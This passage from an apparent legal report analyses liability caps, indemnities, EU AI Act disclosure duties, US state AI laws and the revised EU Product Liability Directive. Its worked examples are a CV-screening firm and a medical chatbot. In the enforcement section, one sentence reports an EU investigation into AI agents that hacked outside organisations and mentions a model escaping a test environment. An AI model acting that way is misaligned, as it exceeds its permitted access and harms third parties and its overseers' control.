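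Under judge-made rules, an Irish tribunal can still interpret an unclear exclusion against the party relying on it, and can disregard an unusually onerous term if the supplier did not draw enough attention to it. Neither rule is likely to help the company here, because Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and caps based on fees are common. The company could avoid the cap by proving fraud. But Irish law has no general ban like California's on limiting liability for gross negligence, so a recruitment company in Dublin could have less protection than one in New York.

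The 1980 Act helps the company more if the provider made a false statement before the company accepted the contract. A clause limiting liability for misrepresentation is enforceable only if it is fair and reasonable. If a provider had falsely stated that its model ranked Polish and English CVs equally well, and the company had chosen the model for that reason, the provider would have to justify its liability cap. If the provider had said nothing about Polish CVs, the company would usually have no misrepresentation claim, because silence does not normally count as a false statement.

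EU law adds little general protection for businesses. The Data Act controls unfair terms that one business imposes on another, but only terms about data. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have controlled unfair terms that model providers imposed on small firms and start-ups, but the final Act does not include that rule.

### How British and German law would treat the same cap

The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also protects businesses. A supplier that uses its own written standard terms can limit its liability for breach only if the limit is reasonable, and the supplier must prove that it is. Courts consider the two sides' bargaining strength, the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

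In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software made a council overestimate its population, which cost it more than £1 million. The supplier's standard terms capped damages at £100,000. The courts found this cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was much larger, had insurance for £50 million and was one of the few firms that could do the work. The CV-screening company could make most of the same points. A provider would respond that one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, a risk that is harder to insure.

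The provider could also cite *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), in which the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap. But the two businesses in that case had comparable bargaining power and had negotiated parts of the contract. A company that clicked "I agree" on a web page has a better case against a cap.

The Act also restricts standard terms that let a supplier provide something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. A company that tested one model and then received another under the same name might use this rule even if it could not prove the new model was defective.

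Anthropic's British customers cannot rely on most of this protection because Irish law governs their contracts. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law if the supplier imposed that choice wholly or mainly to avoid the Act. That purpose would be difficult to prove against a provider that serves all its European customers from Ireland.

German courts control standard terms between businesses even more strictly. Under the Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith. A supplier cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. If it breaches one of its most important duties through ordinary negligence, it can limit its liability, but not below the foreseeable damage typical of that kind of contract. Anthropic's usage policy has rules for ranking job applicants, so Anthropic could hardly argue that discrimination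 claims were unforeseeable, and a court would probably find a cap of 24 cents per CV void.

German courts also strike out an excessive cap instead of reducing it to a reasonable one, and the ordinary statutory rules on damages then apply. This gives suppliers a reason to write moderate terms, because an extreme cap can leave them with no cap. The company would still have to prove a breach, since the court would not add a promise of fairness to the description of the service.

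A Berlin recruitment company would still struggle to use these rules against Anthropic. EU law generally lets businesses in different countries choose the law that governs their contract, and Anthropic's terms specify Irish law. The German rules could help if the company bought the model from a German reseller under German law, but its claim would then be against the reseller.

| | California | Ireland | UK | Germany |
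|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it govern Anthropic's standard contract? | Yes, for most customers outside Europe | Yes, for customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Cap after ordinary negligence | Probably stands | Probably stands | Stands only if reasonable | Probably void |
| Cap after gross negligence | Probably falls | Probably stands | Stands only if reasonable | Void |
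| Cap after fraud | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

### Clauses that make a challenge harder

Anthropic's June 2025 terms contain several clauses that would help it defend the cap. Under one of them, neither side counts as the drafter. Courts traditionally interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, and this clause is meant to prevent that. Without that rule, a customer would have a weaker argument that a dispute over biased rankings falls outside the indemnity it gives Anthropic for claims "related to" its inputs. But Anthropic still wrote the terms, so the clause should not stop a British or German court from treating them as standard terms.

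The terms also describe the liability limits as "an essential basis of the bargain between the parties". This wording supports the argument that the customer paid a lower price in return for accepting more risk, but it is weak evidence of a real bargain when the customer could not change the terms.

A successful challenge might not settle the matter. If a tribunal finds a clause invalid, the parties must negotiate in good faith over a replacement that matches their original intention as closely as possible. Anthropic could propose a new cap just above the one the tribunal rejected. German courts do not accept clauses that require this kind of replacement in standard terms.

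The company also has to make its case in arbitration, before a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin if the company is European. American courts strongly enforce arbitration clauses, and neither American nor Irish courts normally overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. If the arbitrator misapplied section 1668, the company might have no way to correct the mistake.

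Customers also give up the right to bring a class action. If the same bias affected 50 recruitment companies, each would have to pay for its own lawyers and prove separately what Anthropic knew. A class action would let them share the cost of finding that evidence. Arbitration can still help a small company, because it can be quicker than a court case and the arbitrator may know the technology.

Finally, Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice. Newman and Sawicki found that most American courts enforce clauses that let one side change a contract, especially if that side must give notice. Some judges object, however, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court held that such a clause made an arbitration agreement *illusory*, meaning that it did not actually bind the company. Anthropic's clause is easier to defend than many because it requires notice and does not apply changes retroactively.

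The changes can be significant. Under the May 2024 version, every customer contracted with Anthropic's American company. European customers now contract with the Irish subsidiary, so they have to bring their claims against a different company. A customer that dislikes a change can leave at any time, but the CV-screening company might need ten weeks to test and audit another model, and by then the new terms would have applied for more than a month.

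### Why striking out a cap supplies no information

A company that successfully challenged a term would get more money after something had gone wrong, but it would not learn which languages the provider had tested, what had happened to other customers or when the model would next change. Contract law normally removes an unfair term and applies the general rules instead. Those rules can require reasonable care or compensation, but they do not usually require a supplier to hand over its test results.

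The same is true of Rakoff's proposal, which would do more for customers than Californian or Irish law does. If a court refused to enforce the warranty disclaimer, the company might gain an implied promise that the model was fit for ranking applicants, and could sue if it wasn't. But the company would still have to discover the bias first, and an applicant's complaint might be the first sign of it.

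Without the cap, providers would have a stronger financial reason to look for defects. But a provider could fix the defects it found, or decide not to offer the model for recruitment, without telling customers.

Rules that apply only to dishonest or extreme conduct can also discourage providers from disclosing information. If a provider publishes a detailed claim about fairness and the claim is false, it risks unlimited liability for fraud in California and a weaker liability cap in Ireland. Publishing nothing avoids most of that risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise the provider to disclose less, even though the CV-screening company needs that information.

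Invalid terms can also keep influencing customers who do not know they are invalid. A company that reads that it can recover only $120,000 may never ask a lawyer whether this is true. Newman and Sawicki therefore recommend penalizing providers that overuse one-sided terms, as well as voiding some of those terms. Penalties would give providers a reason to remove the terms, but they would not give the company the error rate on German CVs. For that, it needs a promise in the contract or a law that requires disclosure before anyone has suffered a loss.

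## Laws that make providers inform downstream firms

The EU AI Act already requires most model providers to document their models for the firms that build on them. The CV-screening company can ask for this documentation now, a year before its own high-risk duties begin, without negotiating for it or proving a loss. But the list of required information is short and leaves out test results, incidents and advance notice of changes. From December 2027, another rule will require the company and its provider to agree in writing on whatever else the company needs. American laws give the company little beyond what model providers must tell the public.

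### What model providers must hand over now

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a model provider must draw up documentation and keep it up to date for firms that "intend to integrate" the model into an AI system. Because this covers firms that haven't yet integrated the model, a CV-screening company can ask for the documents and compare two providers before it signs a contract.

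The documentation has to contain every item in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of AI system it can go into
- the usage policy and the licence
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the versions of related software
- the architecture and number of parameters (the learned numbers)
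- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools a firm needs to integrate the model
- the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, its origin and how the provider curated it

Much of this is ordinary product information. The company's engineers need the maximum input size to know whether a long CV will fit, but it won't help them judge whether the rankings are fair. The number of parameters, which providers of closed models often keep secret, is even less useful.

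The list is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give system builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. A provider could therefore supply every item on the list and still break the law if it left out a serious weakness it knew about.

Regulators are entitled to much more information than downstream firms. On request, a model provider must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority a description of how it trained and tested the model, along with its evaluation results. Annex XI, which governs this documentation, also covers methods for detecting bias in the data, which Annex XII omits. The AI Office could therefore read a provider's bias tests, but the company that has to keep the rankings fair has no express right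 to see them.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but ComplianceHub notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market when the duties began. If OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 in Europe from its release in April 2025, the later deadline applies, and OpenAI will have retired the model by then.

### Who is owed nothing directly

Article 53 entitles firms that build AI systems to documentation from the model provider. An employer that buys the CV software, its applicants and any auditor it hires do not build AI systems, so the provider owes them no documentation. They can all read the summary of training content that Article 53 requires providers to publish, but that summary is for the general public and was not designed for checking a hiring tool.

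An employer could gain the right to information under Article 53 by building its own ranking tool on a provider's API. It would then be the provider of an AI system, with all the duties of that role. If its recruiters only paste CVs into ChatGPT, it remains a deployer and has no such right.

Firms that use open-weight models may also not receive the documentation that Article 53 requires. The article exempts a model if its licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most advanced models. A recruitment company that downloaded a small open model would therefore have to rely on the model card alone.

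### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 53. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which separates information for downstream firms from information for authorities. According to Punzi and colleagues, the form encourages providers to record a model's purpose, known limitations and integration requirements, but largely keeps the Act's limits on what downstream firms may see.

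Another commitment in the same chapter is more useful to the CV-screening company. Signatories publish contact details for requests and agree to give downstream firms further information those firms need to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories must normally answer within 14 days, although they may protect confidential information. They also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, which could help the company explain a ranking from a model the provider has since replaced.

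OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that builds on xAI's model therefore cannot rely on the 14-day deadline. xAI must still give that company the documentation required by Article 53, and must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

Signing the Code does not prove that a provider complies, and the European Union's July 2026 amendments confirmed that the codes create no presumption of conformity. The CV-screening company is not a party to the Code, and its contract with the provider does not mention the Code. If OpenAI took two months to answer a request, the company would struggle to sue over the missed deadline, but it could use the delay as evidence in a complaint to the AI Office.

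Suppose the company asks Anthropic how often Claude makes serious errors when it ranks CVs in German. If Anthropic has the figures, the company has a good case for seeing them, because Anthropic's usage policy allows ranking applicants and an error rate in German is plainly information about the model's limitations. Anthropic would have a weak argument if it replied that the company does not need the figures for compliance until its high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The duty to explain a model's limitations already applies, and the company has to prepare its software before the deadline.

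The company's case is much harder if Anthropic has never run such a test, because Article 53 requires a provider to document its model but does not clearly require a new test for each customer's use. Even "we have not tested this" would be a useful answer, because the company could then run its own test and warn employers in the meantime.

The table shows how far Article 53, Annex XII and the Code together meet the company's seven information needs today.

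| Information need | What the company can get | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | Limitations needed for a good understanding of the model, plus answers to requests | Partly met |
| Test results | No item on the list; a request may succeed if the company needs the results to comply | Unmet |
| Data provenance | Type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it, but not necessarily which applicants it represents poorly | Partly met |
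| Notice of changes | Updated documentation, with no duty to warn customers beforehand | Unmet |
| Notice of incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to authorities, not customers | Unmet |
| Version records | Release date and old versions of the documentation, but no record of which version produced a particular ranking | Partly met |
| Right to test | No permission to attack the model and no special access | Unmet |

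### Written agreements from December 2027

Another part of the Act could cover the remaining needs. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to "fully comply" with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This requirement takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

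The 2024 version of the rule covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, so it was open to dispute whether a model was a component. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list. The European Union also introduced fines for breaking the rule, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, in the versions of May and June 2025, fall far short of such an agreement. They require customers to evaluate outputs but do not specify what test results, warnings or technical access the customer will receive. Both providers will probably publish a standard addendum, since they can't negotiate separately with every small customer. The CV-screening company could at least judge that addendum against the wording of Article 25. If the addendum offered only a link to the system card,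 the company could reasonably object that a system card does not enable it to comply fully.

The duty binds both sides, so if the provider refuses to sign an adequate agreement, the company is arguably breaking the law too. Small firms pay the lower of the two maximum fines, so with a turnover of €4 million the company would risk up to €120,000. It could remind the provider that both of them face a fine, but if that failed it would have to change providers or keep selling without the agreement. Article 25 does not address what should happen when the weaker party has asked for an agreement and been refused. A sensible authority would pursue the provider, but the company cannot count on that.

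The company would have less work if it relied on the exemption for software already on the market, but it might lose its best legal argument for getting more information. While the exemption lasted, a provider could argue that the company had nothing to comply with and so needed no agreement.

Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have no duty to provide documentation under Article 53 and still need an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on its model. A developer cannot realistically sign contracts with the thousands of people who may download its model. It might put the necessary terms in the licence, but it can hardly anticipate what each firm will need.

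The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements. They would help a company of 40 people far more than a bank with its own lawyers. Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the AI Office had not yet published the terms.

### When a provider has ruled out high-risk use

Article 25 has a separate rule for a firm that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If a consultancy sets up a finished chatbot to rank applicants and sells the result, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate closely with the consultancy. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

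These rights are more specific than anything the CV-screening company gets under Article 53, but the rule normally does not apply to the company because it built its own system on a model. A firm that repurposes a finished chatbot can therefore have a clearer right to test than one that designed its software for recruitment from the start. The CV-screening company will have to get similar rights through its written agreement.

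The original provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It is uncertain how clear a usage policy must be to meet this test. Anthropic allows customers to rank job applicants on certain conditions, so it would struggle to argue that it had ruled out recruitment. OpenAI requires human review for high-stakes actions, but this does not rule out recruitment either. Google's ban on clinical use of the Gemini API is much closer to a clear exclusion, although the exception is about systems and the API supplies a model.

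The exception is reasonable when a provider has not prepared its product for hospitals or employers and tells them so, because it would be unfair to make the provider support a use it tried to prevent. But a provider can also avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its policy that bans such uses, and it has less reason to enforce the ban if it earns money from customers who ignore it. A manufacturer that ignored the ban would lose its right to the provider's help with the uses in which mistakes can injure people.

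The rule on written agreements has no such exception. In practice, though, a provider that forbids a use would refuse to sign an agreement supporting it, so the manufacturer would need to find another model.

### How large the gaps are

Punzi and colleagues, who built a compliance checklist for recruitment software, conclude that the Act leaves downstream firms with large gaps in their information. They point out that a downstream firm must assess and declare the conformity of its whole system, but the details it needs about the model go only to authorities. Providers can withhold more by claiming trade secrets, and those that don't sign the Code have wide discretion over how to comply. The gaps also affect recruiters, who cannot oversee the software properly if they don't understand its scores, and applicants, who may receive poor explanations.

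Their comparison of the two annexes is convincing, but three things limit the conclusion. They rely on the Act's 2024 text, so they don't account for the amendment that names AI models in the rule on written agreements. They could have given more weight to Article 53's general duty to explain limitations, which goes further than the list. And they analysed the law without asking any provider for its documentation, so they cannot show how much a firm would receive.

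A model provider would probably object that its trade secrets deserve protection. Article 53 expressly preserves them. Article 25 also does so when a firm takes over an existing system, but its trade secrets clause does not cover the paragraph on written agreements. The CV-screening company is still not entitled to the provider's secrets, because general trade secret law applies and a recital (one of the Act's explanatory notes) describes these agreements as working without compromising the supplier's trade secrets. As with voluntary disclosure, the objection is strong for training methods but weak for error rates.

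Providers can also argue that the duty should be proportionate. The Act's recitals support this by calling for information in proportion to what downstream firms need. A provider with hundreds of thousands of customers cannot prepare a separate report for each. However, proportionality favours disclosing facts that many customers need. If 500 recruitment companies each spent €20,000 on the same general bias test, they would spend €10 million in total. If the provider could run one thorough test for €200,000 and send them all the results, the total cost would fall by 98%. Each company would still have to test its own product, but it could use the results to decide which biases to test for.

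The best reply to the paper is that a downstream firm can test its own system, and some of the paper's own material supports this. Punzi and colleagues give seven sample questions about software that scores applicants, with examples of evidence for each. For all seven, a firm using a closed model could collect at least some of this evidence, such as by comparing scores across groups or logging outputs to detect odd patterns. For two of them, the suggested evidence includes the provider's model card. A company that tests carefully can therefore answer more of the checklist than the paper's conclusion suggests.

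Downstream firms cannot learn about future changes or other customers' incidents through testing. This information is among the easiest for a provider to share, because it could send the same short message to every affected customer. The Act's most obvious omission is that it does not require providers to send one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for model providers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information, examine a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, a far stronger incentive than a liability cap of $120,000.

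The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers, including fines, for cases in which talks are not enough. Dialogue can get a mistake corrected quickly, but the Commission describes the talks so far as concerning systemic risk, and a downstream firm cannot know whether anyone has raised the documentation it needs.

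Formal action began on 24 August, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

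The AI Office then turned to incidents at AI labs. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The investigation's outcome could clarify what providers must tell the authorities about incidents, but it won't settle whether the CV-screening company is entitled to a bias test.

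Fines for model providers may take a long time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. That act's main duties began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings within months, but it did not impose its first fine, on X, until December 2025. On a similar timetable, the first fine for a model provider would come in late 2028, well after the CV-screening company needs its documentation.

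### Whether a downstream firm can complain or sue

A downstream firm can complain to the European Commission about a model provider. The complaint must identify the provider's contact point, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the firm thinks the provider broke them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 89*). On 31 July, the Commission opened a channel for these complaints (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). It provides a form, accepts complaints in any official EU language and treats them as confidential, but does not accept anonymous ones.

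The CV-screening company's complaint would be strongest if it had first sent the provider a precise written request. It could then attach the request, the reply, and a short explanation of which duty it could not meet without the missing information. An official could check a statement like "We asked Anthropic on 3 March whether it had tested the model on German CVs, and received only a link to the system card", whereas "Anthropic has not told us enough" would probably achieve little.

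The Commission promises to examine the information and to tell the firm if the complaint is outside its remit. It sets no deadline for a decision and does not promise that the firm will receive the documents. A small firm may hesitate to put its name to a complaint about a supplier that can suspend its access. Confidential treatment reduces the risk of suspension, but a provider could easily guess who had complained if only one customer had asked about German CVs.

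Employers cannot use this channel, and the European Commission's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties, according to the tool's page. But employers can complain about problems with the CV software itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant national authority. An applicant or employer could file such a complaint against the CV-screening company, which might then have to explain to the authority why its provider had told it so little.

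Suing is harder because the Act does not give downstream firms a right to damages when a provider withholds documentation. Some national laws allow claims for breach of a statute that protects the claimant, but it is unsettled whether Article 53 is such a statute.

A contract claim may work better, at least against Anthropic, because withholding the documentation would arguably also break Anthropic's contractual promise to comply with the law. Damages would still be capped at $120,000, and the company would have to show that the missing documentation caused its loss. But it might ask the arbitrator to order Anthropic to hand over the documentation, which could help more than damages if the order came early enough. The promise could become more useful in December 2027, when Anthropic will also have a legal duty to make a written agreement.

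### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado has come closest among American states to a rule like the European one. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers information about intended uses, training data, known limitations and how they had evaluated the system for discrimination. Unlike the EU rules, it would also have required a developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days.

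Legislators postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. Developers of technology used in important decisions, such as hiring, will have to tell deployers about its intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations and how people should review its results. They will also have to tell deployers about material updates. The new law appears to drop the duty to report discrimination to deployers.

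For the CV software, the developer is most naturally the CV-screening company, and the deployer is the employer. Colorado's law therefore gives employers a right to information from the company, but may not give the company a right to information from the provider that trained the model. A provider that sells a model for general use can argue that it did not develop a hiring tool, though this argument is weaker if it advertises the model for recruitment. If the argument succeeds, the company will have to describe limitations to employers without being able to demand information about them from the provider.

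California and New York regulate model providers themselves, but mainly to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

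The list of languages could be somewhat useful to the CV-screening company. If German were missing, the company would have a good reason to consider a different model, but German could be listed without anyone having tested the model on German CVs. A smaller model, which a recruitment company might choose to save money, can also fall below the computing threshold.

Under SB 53, customers receive the same report as everyone else. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the firms using the model, and biased rankings would not count as such an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a customer cannot sue a developer for leaving something out.

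New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, applies from 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The report still goes to the government. If the state published a warning, the CV-screening company could benefit from it like anyone else, but the Act gives the company no separate right to a warning.

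| Law | Who must disclose | Who receives the information | What the CV-screening company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53 | Most model providers | Firms that build AI systems; authorities receive more | Basic documentation and an explanation of limitations |
| EU Article 25, from December 2027 | Suppliers to high-risk systems | The firm that builds the system | Whatever the written agreement specifies |
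| Colorado, from January 2027 | Developers of decision-making technology | Deployers | Possibly nothing from the model provider; it must inform employers |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public; incident reports go to the state | The public report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | The public; incident reports go to the state | The public framework |

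### Audits under the White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

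Dates have been announced for hiring the auditors and writing the standards, but not for showing customers the results. An audit of internal controls might also check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without examining how its model treats job applicants. Even so, a customer would learn something from a finding that a provider regularly released new versions before finishing its tests.

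OpenAI and Anthropic could give customers a summary of the new audits, with the confidential details removed, the same way they share their security reports. Unless the standards or a contract require the summary, the CV-screening company will have to ask for it, and the provider can refuse.

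## Laws that limit how far contracts can shift liability

A contract binds only the parties to it. A rejected applicant or an injured patient who never accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms is not subject to their liability caps, warranty disclaimers or arbitration clauses. If the law gives that person a claim against the model provider, they can sue in court for the full amount.

Even when a law lets outsiders sue the provider, the provider can use the customer's indemnity to recover from the customer what it pays them. This is easiest under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

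Under California law, a party seeking an indemnity for its own active negligence needs particularly clear and explicit wording, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008). OpenAI's indemnity clause refers to claims related to the customer's application, so a customer could argue that it does not clearly cover a defect that OpenAI negligently caused. European customers cannot rely directly on this case, because Irish law governs their contracts.

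### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

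The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an update can count as a substantial modification. A company that has sold its software since 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its provider retires a model and the forced switch to another creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

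The firm that sells the finished product is liable for the whole product, including its components. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective. The Directive does not mention foundation models, but its definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs in order to work, and a hosted model easily fits that definition. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer, which for Claude could be Anthropic's Irish subsidiary.

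No contract can limit this liability towards the injured person, even a patient who clicked "I agree" before using a chatbot. National law cannot cap it either.

Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into its product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the developer is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers weights that a large company gives away. Januschewsky (2026) suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool's business context matters more than its price, which would leave many commercial developers liable.

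### A medical chatbot that injures a patient

Suppose a company in Munich sells hospitals a chatbot that drafts answers to patients' questions, and a hospital pharmacist approves each answer. The company pays a model provider €50,000 a year. In 2027, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The model drafts an answer saying she can, the pharmacist approves it without reading it carefully, and she suffers internal bleeding. Her treatment and lost income come to €200,000.

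She can claim the full amount from the Munich company, and from the model provider if its model was defective. The pharmacist's mistake does not reduce what either company owes her. If her health insurer has paid for the treatment and taken over her claim, it can sue as well.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A notice that answers may be wrong would not be enough to meet this standard, because under the Directive's recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

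The companies could reply that she was injured by information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a harmful health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot is different because the software itself produces an answer to one patient's question, and the Directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient has the better argument, but no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

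The model provider has a stronger defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The provider would argue that the Munich company should have checked drug interactions against a medical database. That argument is persuasive if the provider warned customers that the model made mistakes about medicines, but much less so if it advertised the model for patient care.

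To decide this, the court needs evidence about the model. Once the patient shows that her claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and may have to compile it into new documents. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is still too complex for the patient to prove, the court presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. The Directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

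So the patient could obtain test results that the Munich company had no right to see. But if she sues only the Munich company, it can disclose only what it has, which probably does not include the provider's tests. The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, such as the provider in this case. The company might have to rebut a presumption about a model it cannot inspect, so it should try to bring the provider into the case as early as national procedure allows.

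### Who pays after the patient

The ban on limiting liability protects injured people, not companies. A company that has compensated an injured person can claim from another liable company, but national law governs that claim, and the contract between the two companies can still restrict it.

Suppose the court finds both companies liable and attributes the error entirely to the model. If the patient collects from the Munich company, it can seek €200,000 from OpenAI, but a cap of one year's fees could limit its recovery to €50,000. If she collects from OpenAI, and OpenAI has spent €60,000 on its defence, the May 2025 indemnity could require the Munich company to pay €260,000.

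Under Anthropic's terms, the deploying company would normally owe no indemnity if it had complied with the usage policy. But the policy requires a meaningful review before anyone acts on medical advice, and Anthropic could argue that the pharmacist's approval did not qualify.

If the Munich company goes bankrupt, however, the provider has to bear the patient's loss itself. The Directive therefore gives providers a financial reason to care how safely their smallest customers use a model, even where the contract assigns the whole cost to those customers.

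The Directive specifically allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software maker whose component it uses. This could help a start-up that supplies a specialised model to a large hospital-software company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allowed such agreements. That suggests larger suppliers can also limit repayment claims in Germany, subject to its strict control of standard terms.

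### National differences

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and some will clearly be late. Reed Smith reviewed their progress less than four months before the deadline and found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and another twelve countries had drafts. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in the other five, including Spain. Germany's law followed in October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

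A directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a country writes it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The new laws will also differ in some respects. Most of the drafts that Freeman and colleagues compared let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's did not. Where this defence exists, it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew. A provider that had seen the warfarin error in its own tests could hardly use this defence. Finland and Sweden also proposed wording that may help claimants benefit from the presumptions in complex cases.

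### Why the Directive does little for rejected applicants

The Directive probably would not cover the CV-screening company's biased rankings. It covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, and its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Patient's treatment costs and lost income | Yes |
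| Patient's pain and suffering | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| Applicant's lost salary after an unfair rejection | No |
| Discrimination against the applicant | No |
| Applicant's medically recognised depression | Possibly, if a defect in the software caused it |
| Leak of the applicant's CV | No; data protection law applies |
| CV-screening company's cost of rebuilding its software | No; only individuals can suffer compensable harm |

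The entry for depression is a narrow exception because few applicants could qualify for it. They would have to prove that the illness came from a defect in the software and not from months of unemployment, and that the public expects recruitment software to protect against such harm.

The same limit applies to agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable under the Directive for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

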